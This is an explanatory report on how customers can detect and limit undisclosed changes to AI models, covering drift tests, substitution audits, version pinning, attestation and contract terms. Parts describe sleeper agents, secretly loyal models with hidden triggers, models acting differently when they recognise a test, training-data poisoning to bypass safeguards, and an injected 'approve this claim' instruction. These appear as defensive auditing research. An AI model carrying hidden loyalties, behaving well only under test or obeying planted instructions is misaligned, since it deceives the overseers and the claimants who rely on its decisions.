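A customer can look for a change by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. An unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways because the sampling step involves chance, so comparing one old answer with one new answer proves little. The customer needs several answers from each date and a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

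Suppose the agency picks 25 prompts and stores ten answers to each on the day it approves a snapshot. A month later it sends the same prompts again, ten times each, and then works through three steps:

1. It measures how similar the answers to each prompt are within the old group, within the new group, and between the groups. The test statistic is the average similarity among old answers, plus the average among new answers, minus twice the average between old and new. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.
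2. It pools the answers to each prompt, deals them at random into two new groups and calculates the statistic again. After 1,000 repetitions it knows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.
3. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it concludes that the model has changed.

This test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. An agency that ran it daily would have about 18 false alarms a year, so frequent testing needs a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the test's power, the probability that it catches a real change.

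*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for language models. It scores two answers as similar when the same word fragments appear at the same positions. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes that included storing the weights less precisely to save money and adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words.

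They also retrained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia passages. Retraining for one purpose can therefore detectably change answers on unrelated subjects, which helps a customer who does not know which subject an insider might have altered.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and her colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the models themselves for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from Meta's weights, and some differed from the original model more than another company's model would have. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any optimization that would alter answers. Liang, a coauthor, cofounded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but Gao and her colleagues state that no host saw the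 work before publication.

The agency could not repeat this audit on Claude or GPT, because their weights are secret. It could compare a model's current outputs with its earlier ones, or compare the same snapshot on Anthropic's servers and on Bedrock. Differences between two hosts can have innocent causes, such as different hardware. But if the two had matched for months and one then changed, the agency would know which host to ask about first.

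### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

A cheap test can run often, which shortens the time a change goes unnoticed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for services that return the probabilities behind each word fragment as well as the fragment itself. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one fragment in reply, and compares the average probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1 prices, testing one model every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and her colleagues. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single extra step of training.

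Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. One was among xAI's 14 endpoints and none was among OpenAI's 19, which is modest evidence that OpenAI does not change its API models between versions. Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes were to models with published weights, which are often hosted by a company other than the developer. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

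Only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned word probabilities. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues avoids the need for them by using prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally begins its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts it sometimes begins with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one word more likely, so the other stops appearing.

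Daily checks of 53 endpoints with this method over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average endpoint.

An alarm from either method shows only that something changed, and new hardware can set one off as well as new weights. The agency would then have to run its 500 old claims to find out whether the change affected its work. The methods also have blind spots:

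- Every method in the 2025 study struggled most when the change consisted of training a small set of extra weights. This was one of the three techniques Anthropic had listed for quietly limiting Fable 5.
- A rule that applies only to certain subjects or customers would leave the answer to "x" unchanged.
- The developer could recognize the test requests and send back stored answers.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught faking its answers would suffer more than one caught making an undisclosed update. That risk may deter a company, but an insider acting alone may care less about the company's reputation. The agency can make faking answers harder by sending its tests from its usual account and making them look like real claims.

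### Undisclosed substitution

The clearest evidence of customers receiving a different model from the one they paid for concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", its term for services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not sell. It found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and tested three of the services in detail.

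Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints. Eleven failed an identity test that compared their answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when the researchers bought it from Google, but about 37% when they bought it through the three resellers. They caution that an unexpected answer may come from a faulty connection, and that even a match with a cheaper model suggests a swap but does not prove it or show intent. The study used the developers' own services as the standard, so it provides no evidence about whether developers substitute models themselves.

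An agency whose contractor might be buying from a reseller can compare the reseller's model with the developer's if it can also buy from the developer. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that makes this comparison by identifying a model from the limits of its knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), auditors using another method flagged a different model in 78% of audits and the same model with a slightly altered randomness setting in 8%.

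Sending only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies tested its own method for catching a host that does this with 10% of requests. Honest hosts also differ in things such as randomness settings and hidden default prompts, but those differences shift all the answers together. The method corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to write.

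With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, TokenRhythm's test caught the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest endpoints, it gave a false alarm at most 7% of the time. TokenRhythm also adapted the older test by Gao and her colleagues to tolerate the same honest differences, but the adapted test caught none of the 10% substitutions on short answers.

The new method still performs poorly in the case most relevant to a developer's customers. When the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the method never detected a 10% substitution in longer answers, and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It also requires the claimed model's weights, so a customer of Claude or GPT could not use it to find out whether the developer was sending some requests to an older model.

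### How many decisions reviewers would have to check

A customer can check the system's decisions for changes without knowing which model is running. Any customer can calculate in advance how long a change would take to detect this way.

As an illustration, suppose an organization's agents make 200,000 decisions a day and reviewers check a random 2,000 of them. From long experience the organization knows that 3% of decisions are wrong, so reviewers expect to find about 60 errors a day. The number varies by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation in the error rate:

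standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

With a usual error rate of p = 0.03 and n = 2,000 decisions checked, the standard error is about 0.38 percentage points.

If a change adds 2 percentage points of error, reviewers should find about 100 errors on the first day instead of 60. That is about 5 standard errors above normal, which would almost never happen by chance.

If a change adds only 0.2 points, they should find about 64 errors, which looks like an ordinary day. The formula can be rearranged to show how many checks the organization would need:

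n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here d is the added error and z is the number of standard errors the organization requires before raising an alarm. With d = 0.002 and z = 3, the organization needs about 65,000 checks, which takes 33 days. By then the change has altered about 13,000 decisions. Because d is squared, a change one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many checks to find.

This estimate is fairly optimistic because it assumes that reviewers recognize every error, that the cases do not become harder, and that the organization knows its old error rate exactly. If the organization had to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size, it would need about twice as many checks.

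Reviewers who track only the average error rate can also miss a change aimed at one group. Suppose the 2 points of extra error fall only on a district that supplies 1% of the decisions. The overall error rate rises by 0.02 points, and random checks would take about nine years to reveal it. Reviewers could find the change in a day with about 650 checks of that district, but they would first need a reason to look there. If they watched 100 districts separately, some would eventually look suspicious by chance.

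The benefits agency handles far fewer claims, but it can count refusals without paying reviewers. In the earlier example, an insider made its agents refuse 840 of the 4,000 weekly claims instead of 800. With a usual refusal rate of 20%, the same formula gives about four weeks for the increase to reach 3 standard errors. However, refusals also rise and fall with rents, seasons and rule changes, so the agency might attribute the increase to one of these. Rerunning the 500 old claims avoids this problem because the claims stay the same. But a tilt that changed one decision in a hundred would change only about five of the 500, and the model's ordinary variation might change as many.

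### Behavior that appears only under rare conditions

Suppose the altered behavior depends on a condition that arises in only ten of the 200,000 daily decisions. On a given day, the reviewers have about a 10% chance of checking even one of those ten. If they do, they will see one more error among about 60.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that sleeper agents, models with hidden behavior, could keep that behavior through safety training. Training meant to provoke and remove bad behavior could instead hide it, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

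In a 2025 audit, one group of researchers trained models with hidden objectives, and other groups with different amounts of access tried to find the objectives. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 paper, describes the results of direct questioning in that audit as mixed. Some auditors had better results with tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

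Lamerton and Roger then tested whether audits could detect secret loyalties. Their models, based on the open Qwen 2.5 family, behaved normally in most conversations. But when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician.

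The auditors could talk to the models but could not examine the weights or the training data. They used five methods, including asking the model outright and writing the beginning of its reply for it. They also used Petri, a program in which one AI model questions another. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew:

| What the auditors knew | Success of the five methods | Results with Petri |
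|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from ordinary models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on the model and method | No clear difference |
| Both | 18% for the mid-sized model, against 4–8% when auditors named other politicians | Loyal behavior in 40–50% of runs, but ordinary models also gave loyal-looking answers, in up to 70% of runs |

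The zeros are fairly reliable because they come from more than 3,000 attempts across seven models. However, the auditors wrote only ten prompts for each method at each level. Each figure in the fourth row comes from 30 attempts, so 17% represents five successes. The models were also small by current standards, and nobody has published the same experiment on a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The Defense Department's evaluators would start from the second row at best. To do better, an auditor could test the model on a list of possible beneficiaries and conditions, using similar names as controls. With 100 names, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive, though a government might pay for a search of this size before giving a model to its army. The search would find nothing if the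 right name or condition was missing from the list.

### What access to weights and training records adds

To detect a hidden behavior, an auditor who can only talk to the model has to create the condition that triggers it. With the training records, the auditor can look for the examples that taught the behavior, without guessing when it will appear.

Lamerton and Roger tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how concerning they were. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of the five with the highest rating were planted, and at about 3%, one of three was. These counts are small, but one suspicious example is enough to start an investigation.

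The planted conversations were unusually easy to recognize because they encouraged violence and sabotage. Examples that taught a model to be slightly stricter about housing claims from one district would look much more ordinary. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also warns that harmless-looking data can sometimes pass on a trait, so reading the data is not enough. The records must also be complete, and an insider who controls training may be able to alter them. The agenda therefore recommends that developers restrict access to the training process for everyone, including executives.

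An auditor who has the weights can run a private copy of the model as often as necessary, so the developer cannot send the auditor's questions to a different model. The auditor can also record the model's internal calculations. Other researchers have detected sleeper agents with linear probes, simple programs that learn to recognize a pattern in those calculations. It is unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them. A loyalty may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, because a model can contain a lot of information about a president without favoring that president.

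Few customers have this access. The benefits agency would have to rely on evaluators embedded at the developer or on any audit rights in its contract. Even some customers who hold their own copy of a model, such as the sealed server version of Gemini, cannot look inside it.

### Models that recognize a test

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, because the scenario is artificial or no real user would ask the question. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, passing a test is weak evidence that it behaves well in real use, though failing one is still evidence of a problem. Suppose a test would expose a secretly loyal model half the time if the model could not distinguish the test from real use. If the model detects the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 10% of the time.

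Lamerton and Roger's audits produced zeros because the models had learned to respond to a condition that the auditors' conversations did not meet, not because the models recognized the tests. A model that also recognized tests would be even harder to catch.

The agency has an advantage over professional auditors because its everyday work consists of routine files. It can mix old claims into the live queue, with the dates updated, so that neither the model nor an insider's software on the developer's servers has an obvious way to tell them from new ones. It could also submit pairs of claims that differ only in the applicant's district. If claims from one district are refused more often, the agency has found a bias without having to guess anyone's motive, although it would still have to choose which details to vary.

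The choice of what to test for also depends on who is testing. An essay on Policy Gradients, a think tank's website, argues that US government auditors have good reason to look for models that favor a developer or a foreign power. But they work for the executive branch and have no such incentive to look for models that favor it. A developer's internal auditors are in a similar position if a model is most likely to favor their own chief executive.

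## Fixed versions and customer-held copies as technical limits

Customers may need weeks or years to detect a small change to a model, so some try to keep unapproved changes out. Their options range from naming a fixed version in each request to running a copy on a network with no outside connection. Stronger measures block more of the ways insiders at the developer could change the model, but they cost more.

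### Pinning a version

Pinning a model version is the easiest measure to adopt. It stops each new release from changing the weights that process the benefits agency's claims, but an insider can still change the filters, the routing and any higher-ranking instructions. The agency also has to trust the developer, because only the developer's own controls prevent someone from loading different weights under the old name.

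Developers differ in how firmly they promise that a fixed version of a model will not change. Anthropic makes the promise without qualification, whereas Google tells users of its Gemini API only that stable models "usually don't change", and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it had replaced that model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same day, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released for general use eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning about either model, though the company may have emailed customers.

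Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models through a separate service, typically returns an error when a request names a retired model. An error would be better for the benefits agency than a model it had not tested, because the agency would notice the error.

Providers can also change pinned models to repair them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. If the agency had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned payslips and approved it on September 23, its results would have been out of date two days later, even though the model's name had not changed. Customers could not have refused the change even if it had not been a repair.

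OpenAI has also made its most capable models harder for outsiders to check. GPT-6 Astra does not return word probabilities or accept a custom randomness setting, so neither of the cheap hourly tests by Chauvin and colleagues would work on it without modification. A separate OpenAI program monitors Astra's agent work and can stop a conversation for review, whichever version the customer has specified.

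Pinning a model version costs almost no money, but the customer quickly falls behind. An agency that pinned GPT-6 Sol on its release day was two versions behind by November 17, when GPT-6.2 Sol came out.

### Trying a new version on a few claims

When the agency moves to a new version, the contractor can send a random 5% of claims to the new version and leave the rest on the old one. A faulty version would then handle only 200 of the 4,000 weekly claims.

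A trial of the new version works well against large faults. The agency normally refuses 20% of claims. If the new version refused 30%, the agency would need about 144 claims to see a difference of 3 standard errors, which would take less than a week at 200 claims a week. If it refused 21%, the agency would need 14,400 claims, or 72 weeks. Any trial of reasonable length would therefore miss a slight bias. It would also miss a change in behavior set to trigger after the trial ended.

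The trial delays the new version by a few weeks, and the contractor has to run both versions at once. The trial also depends on the old version staying available, which Google's redirection of Gemini 3.7 Flash prevented.

### The customer's own tests

A customer can refuse to adopt any version until it passes the customer's own tests, which can catch faults that ordinary monitoring misses. According to baeke.info (2026), a blog that summarized Microsoft's upgrade advice, a replacement model can change the format of its answers, leave out required fields or use its tools in a different order without causing any errors. The agency's new version might sort every claim correctly but stop recording the reason for each refusal.

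OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so running the agency's 500 old claims costs about $15 if each claim needs 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The caseworkers' time to review the results costs far more. If the new version disagrees with 40 old decisions and each one takes 20 minutes to review, the caseworkers need about 13 hours.

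The agency should keep its tests on its own computers. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that its hosted tool for testing models would close on November 30 and pointed customers to another product, Promptfoo. Storing tests with the developer also lets its insiders study them in advance. Keeping them elsewhere only partly solves this, because a developer-hosted model still receives every test claim. The agency can replace some of the 500 claims each time it runs the tests, so that nobody can prepare a model for a known set.

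Even with fresh claims, the agency tests only what it thought to check. An insider who leaves the weights alone and edits a filter a week after the tests also evades them, so the agency would have to rerun the tests regularly, even when no new version is due.

### A second developer's model

A tested fallback protects the agency when a developer withdraws a model or makes it worse. Microsoft advises customers to have one ready at all times and to name a person responsible for each model in use, and warns that "set-and-forget" is not viable. The fallback has to come from a different developer to cover a dispute with the first. During the Fable 5 suspension, the obvious replacement was another Anthropic model, which would not have helped if the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw all its models.

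Security approval has become less of an obstacle for US agencies that want to switch models. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT and GPT OSS models and Nvidia's Nemotron models received FedRAMP High approval, the strictest level of the federal standard for cloud services, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). They also received Defense Department approval at two levels for sensitive but unclassified work. An agency that already uses Claude on Amazon's government cloud could switch to one of these models without bringing in a new host, though it would still depend on Amazon.

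The second model can also check the first. Suppose the two normally disagree on 5% of claims, or 200 a week. If an insider made one of them refuse 40 extra claims a week, disagreements would rise to nearly 240. The agency could detect that increase at 3 standard errors in under two weeks, compared with about four weeks if it only counted refusals. Seasonal changes would also cause less confusion, because both models process the same claims. At the prices above, running one model on all 4,000 claims costs about $120 a week, and adding the second would roughly double that.

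Using two developers helps less if both models have the same fault. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a think tank report, describes how Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training, which let users get past its model's safeguards. Two developers who train on the same public pages could both take in such text. An insider at one developer usually cannot do this to a rival, because developers keep the data for the later stages of training private.

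### Copies the customer holds

When a customer holds its own copy of a model, the developer has no connection to the running system and so cannot change it in the ways that pinning still allows. The customer no longer relies on the developer's promise, but it does depend on whoever operates the servers. If a contractor operates them, the contractor's staff can do most of what the developer's staff could do before.

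Customers can inspect some copies more than others. They cannot inspect the sealed version of Gemini at all. Developers of open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron, publish the weights for anyone to download. The agency can examine such a model, keep it indefinitely, and compare findings with others who have the same file. An insider who wanted to harm only the agency would have to plant the behavior in a file that everybody gets.

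The main drawback of open weights is lower capability, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Running any copy also costs money. The agency pays $120 a week, or about $6,200 a year, for a developer-hosted model. An engineer to maintain the agency's own servers would cost many times that, not including hardware. Even if its agents used ten times as many tokens, the hosted model would probably still be cheaper. Running its own copy might be cheaper for an organization with hundreds of times as much work.

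New versions also reach a customer-held copy later than a hosted one, because someone has to deliver, install and test each one. A small agency would probably pay a contractor to do all three.

### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network prevents anyone, including the contractor's staff and a cloud company, from reaching the copy remotely. It also prevents a model with a hidden disposition from sending information or receiving a signal over the internet. But somebody can still bring in a document that contains a trigger, and a date can act as a trigger without anyone bringing anything in.

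Isolation would make the agency's work much harder. Applicants file online, so staff would have to copy every claim onto the isolated network and copy the decision back. The network would need its own copy of the income database, which would gradually go out of date. Staff would also have to bring in each new version of the model physically, and would probably put this off. A benefits agency probably cannot justify this extra work the way a military can for its classified work.

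### Dispositions already in the weights

None of the measures described so far protects against a secret loyalty that the developer's insiders trained into a model before delivery. Pinning the version preserves the loyalty, and running the model on an air-gapped server doesn't remove it. The customer's own tests will probably miss it too, as most of the audits by Lamerton and Roger did.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker could hide the behavior by making it depend on two conditions, for instance that the model is working on American code and that the code contains a particular company's name. The developer's tests might well include American code but never that name.

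Freezing a version can even make matters worse. Suppose an insider has planted a loyalty to themselves in one version of a model, and the next version would lack it unless someone planted it again. Every customer that stays on the old version gives the insider more time to use that loyalty.

A second developer's model still helps here, because an insider would need accomplices at both companies to corrupt both models in the same way. If only one were corrupted, the agency would see the effect as disagreements between the models, but only on claims where the loyalty affected a decision.

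### Proving which weights are running

A customer that holds a file of weights can check it with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If a developer publishes the hash of an open-weight model, the customer can compare it with the hash of its own copy.

An attacker who replaced the file might also replace the published hash, so a developer can sign the file. The developer creates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing every saved version during development so that nobody can swap in a separately trained model. This would stop an engineer who has no access to the key, but not a chief executive who orders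 staff to sign the replacement.

A customer of a developer-hosted model never has the file. It can still learn what is running if the server's processor supports hardware attestation, in which the chip itself reports on the software it has loaded. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers this to business customers. On servers with AMD processors, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, it works like this:

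1. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware, the operating system, the software that runs the model, and the firmware and driver of the graphics chip.
2. The customer's software sends the server a random number, which has to appear in the reply. This prevents anyone from sending an old report again.
3. The processor signs the hashes with a key that AMD built into it. The signed report also contains an encryption key that the server created inside its protected memory.
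4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with a published list of approved values. If any of them differ, it refuses to connect.
5. If they all match, it encrypts the customer's request so that only the server it has just checked can read it.

Cohere publishes the source code so that outsiders can rebuild the software and check whether they get the same hashes. But its list of what the hardware measures does not include the weights. If the measured software does not check the weights, someone could load different ones without changing that software.

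*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to close this gap without revealing the weights. The server's software, which is open to inspection, computes a hash of the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed report. Customers can trust the hash because they have already checked the software that computed it. A developer or evaluator can then attach test results to that hash. The similarly titled *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on AWS that ran the tests inside protected hardware, so the developer did not have to show its weights to the auditor.

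With attestation, the agency could confirm every morning that the weights sorting its claims were the ones an evaluator had tested. It still would not know how those weights behave on cases outside the tests. If insiders had trained a loyalty into the model before anyone computed the hash, every check would pass because the corrupted weights would match the hash. Attestation also does not prevent the developer from turning the server off.

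In October 2025 researchers published a physical attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD chips, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog. Anyone with such a key could forge the chips' signed reports, so the customer still has to trust whoever has physical access to the machines.

Mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are slow to produce. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a system that can prove, in up to 15 minutes, that a model with up to 13 billion weights produced a given answer. Even with one proof per claim, the agency's 4,000 weekly claims could take 1,000 hours of computing. TOPLOC is a faster method in which the host records compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations, and a checker uses them to detect changes to the weights or the prompt. Both methods need the host's cooperation.

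### What hosts offered in 2026

The large cloud companies offered attestation mainly for software that customers run themselves. AWS (2025) lets customers check that a rented server matches a configuration they built, and release encryption keys only to servers that match. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in June, in *Verifiable, private AI*, that Google Cloud was offering a preview of protected machines with one of Nvidia's newer graphics chips. A related service already worked with an older Nvidia chip, and customers could have Intel check the attestation reports instead of Google. An agency could use such a service to run an open-weight model and verify the weights itself.

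Customers of closed models had less evidence to rely on. Amazon Bedrock uses a system called Mantle to run some of its models, including the OpenAI and Nvidia models on its government cloud. According to *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS signs every update to Mantle's software and uses attestation on the servers that handle the weights. AWS runs these controls itself, so they protect an agency better against a rogue AWS engineer than against AWS as a company.

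Google had an outside auditor examine the design of Private AI Compute, its protected service for Gemini, and promised to provide tools for independent checks later. Apple went further when it began running its own protected AI service on Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, outside security researchers can verify the company's commitments. Those commitments concern users' privacy, so verifying them would not show whether a model gives slanted answers.

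Some attestation covers less than customers might assume. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined one encrypted service and found that its attestation reports covered neither the software running the model nor the weights.

This is difficult partly because developers use many kinds of chips. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which have different security features. When Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* compared them, Google's chips did not yet support this kind of protection. For an ordinary request to Claude, GPT or Gemini, customers still appear to have to trust what the developer or host tells them about which weights are running.

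### What a frozen version misses

A customer that blocks updates also blocks bug fixes. If the agency had held its own copy of GPT-6 Sol with the September image bug, its agents would have kept misreading scanned payslips until someone installed the fix.

New attacks are a more serious problem. An applicant could hide an instruction such as "approve this claim" in a letter to the agency, and the model might obey it. Attackers share tricks that work, and developers respond with new filters and training. A frozen model remains vulnerable to tricks that become public after its release, and old software on its server has the same problem.

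A customer's delay in updating can also harm other people. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 was meant to protect potential victims of cyberattacks. An organization with a frozen copy would have had little reason of its own to install the filter quickly, and the government could not have recalled that copy by writing to Anthropic. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

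Waiting before accepting each update is a compromise. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted up to five days, and the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning lasted 15 days. A customer that waited three weeks would have avoided all three. But waiting works only because other customers go first and complain, and it doesn't protect against a change aimed at one customer or a change too small for anyone to notice. It also delays urgent repairs by three weeks.

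### Who should approve an update

The developer can control updates alone, the customer can, or each change can require both.

| Who approves | A harmful change by an insider | An urgent repair | Recall of a dangerous model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can reach every customer at once | Can arrive within hours | Takes hours for hosted models | The customer relies on the developer's internal checks |
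| Customer | Waits until the customer installs it | Also waits, perhaps for months | Happens only if the customer agrees | Staff, testing and often an older model |
| Both | Has to pass the customer's tests too | Moves at the speed of the slower party | Also needs the customer, unless an emergency rule applies | Negotiation, and more versions for the developer to maintain |

Attestation makes joint approval technically possible. The developer could deliver encrypted weights, and a key service could release the key only to a server whose software and weights matched a list that both sides had signed. Neither side could then change the model or remove its filters without the other's approval.

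Urgent repairs need a separate rule. The customer could let the developer tighten a filter immediately, with the change lapsing after, say, ten days unless the customer accepted it. Loosening a filter or replacing the weights would always need the customer's approval first. An insider could still abuse the emergency route to block an agency's legitimate work, as overly strict filters sometimes do by accident, but the agency would notice and could switch to its fallback. This risk is more acceptable than an unnoticed change to the weights.

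For systems that decide people's benefits, joint approval with an emergency rule seems the best of the three, but it is hard to get. A developer with thousands of customers has little reason to maintain a separate approval process for one benefits agency, although a defense ministry can demand special terms.

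## Limits in contracts and regulation

A defense ministry can bargain over who approves an update, but a benefits agency usually gets the developer's standard terms or whatever terms its contractor accepted. Those terms, and any public rules that override them, determine what the developer must tell the agency about a change and what the agency can recover if the change does harm.

### What developers promise business customers

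Anthropic promises in its technical documentation that the weights behind each model name will not change and that it will give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for API customers, do not require it to announce changes to a model. They also do not list the technical documentation as part of the contract, so a customer might have trouble enforcing these promises.

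Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the rules, that someone is attacking the service, or that the law forbids it to continue. It can also suspend a customer who would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, although it promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

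Under the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's services agreement, OpenAI must email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. In that time, a customer that uses the model to process claims could test the update on 500 old claims, but could not wait for appeals against its new decisions. OpenAI also guarantees that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, whereas Anthropic supplies Claude "as is". If OpenAI's documentation describes a snapshot as fixed and OpenAI changes the weights, the customer can claim a breach of the agreement.

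OpenAI has since revised the agreement, so some of the details below may have changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an edition dated December 1, 2025. OpenAI uses the same clause on updates, with an addition, in a version for government buyers published by the reseller Carahsoft.

| Subject | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (May 2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|
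| Notice of a change | None in the contract | Email if an update materially reduces functionality |
| Retiring a model | At least 60 days' notice, in the documentation | Usually six months' notice, in the documentation; less for specialized and preview models |
| Suspension | Broken rules, attacks, legal bars, higher costs or a vendor's withdrawal | Broken rules, legal requirements or a security emergency |
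| Ending the contract | 30 days' notice, no reason needed | Only for an uncured serious breach or insolvency |
| Audit | No right for the customer | A copy of the latest security audit reports, once a year |
| Liability | Up to the fees of the previous 12 months | The same, but no cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Refunds | No general right | None unless the law or the agreement provides one |
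| Price changes | 30 days after posting | 14 days after posting |

Google makes no firm promise to API users that a stable Gemini model will stay the same, and it requires air-gapped customers to install each software release within 30 days.

A customer who leaves OpenAI because an update made the service worse may still have to pay the rest of a minimum spending commitment. The unpaid part falls due when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause", and an update that OpenAI was entitled to make may not count as cause.

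The liability caps are hardest on customers who pay little for a model that makes expensive decisions. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the benefits agency's contractor would pay OpenAI about $6,200 a year. If a faulty update made the agents refuse 40 extra claims a week, and nobody noticed for a year, the agency would have to reopen every refusal to separate those claims from the usual 800 a week. Reviewing all 43,700 or so files at 20 minutes each would take about 14,600 hours, or more than seven caseworkers for a year. OpenAI would owe at most about 43 cents for each of those hours.

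OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to willful misconduct or gross negligence. Anthropic's terms make no such exception, but California law governs them outside Europe, and under section 1668 of the state's Civil Code a company cannot contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In 2025 the California Supreme Court applied that rule to clauses that merely limit damages. A contractor could therefore recover far more by proving that someone at the developer meant to do harm than by proving only that the answers were wrong.

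Customers agree to cover OpenAI's costs when outsiders bring claims related to applications the customers built. If refused applicants sued OpenAI, the contractor might even have to pay for OpenAI's defense.

Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to binding arbitration, after 45 days of talks at Anthropic and 60 at OpenAI. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. This matters if a tilt in a model costs each of a thousand customers a little, because no single customer would have enough at stake to pay for the experts.

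Buying through another company can add a second set of terms. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's cloud, customers who used Claude there had a contract with Anthropic itself. OpenAI's *Service Terms* override the customer's main agreement where the two conflict, and they allow OpenAI to remove a custom GPT at any time without notice, including one that a contractor built for a government agency.

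### Rules for US civilian agencies

US federal agencies can insist on terms that most private customers could not get. The White House Office of Management and Budget has issued two memoranda on how they should buy AI. In M-25-22, from April 2025, it told agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to obtain notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a system they use. In M-26-04, from December 2025, it carried out an executive order against "woke AI" and gave agencies until March 2026 to build the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their purchasing of language models. Both are final policy, but neither sets a notice period for changes to a model.

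GSA, which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, took three versions of a contract clause to supply the numbers. It published the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6 for use in all contracts for AI capabilities. After vendors asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

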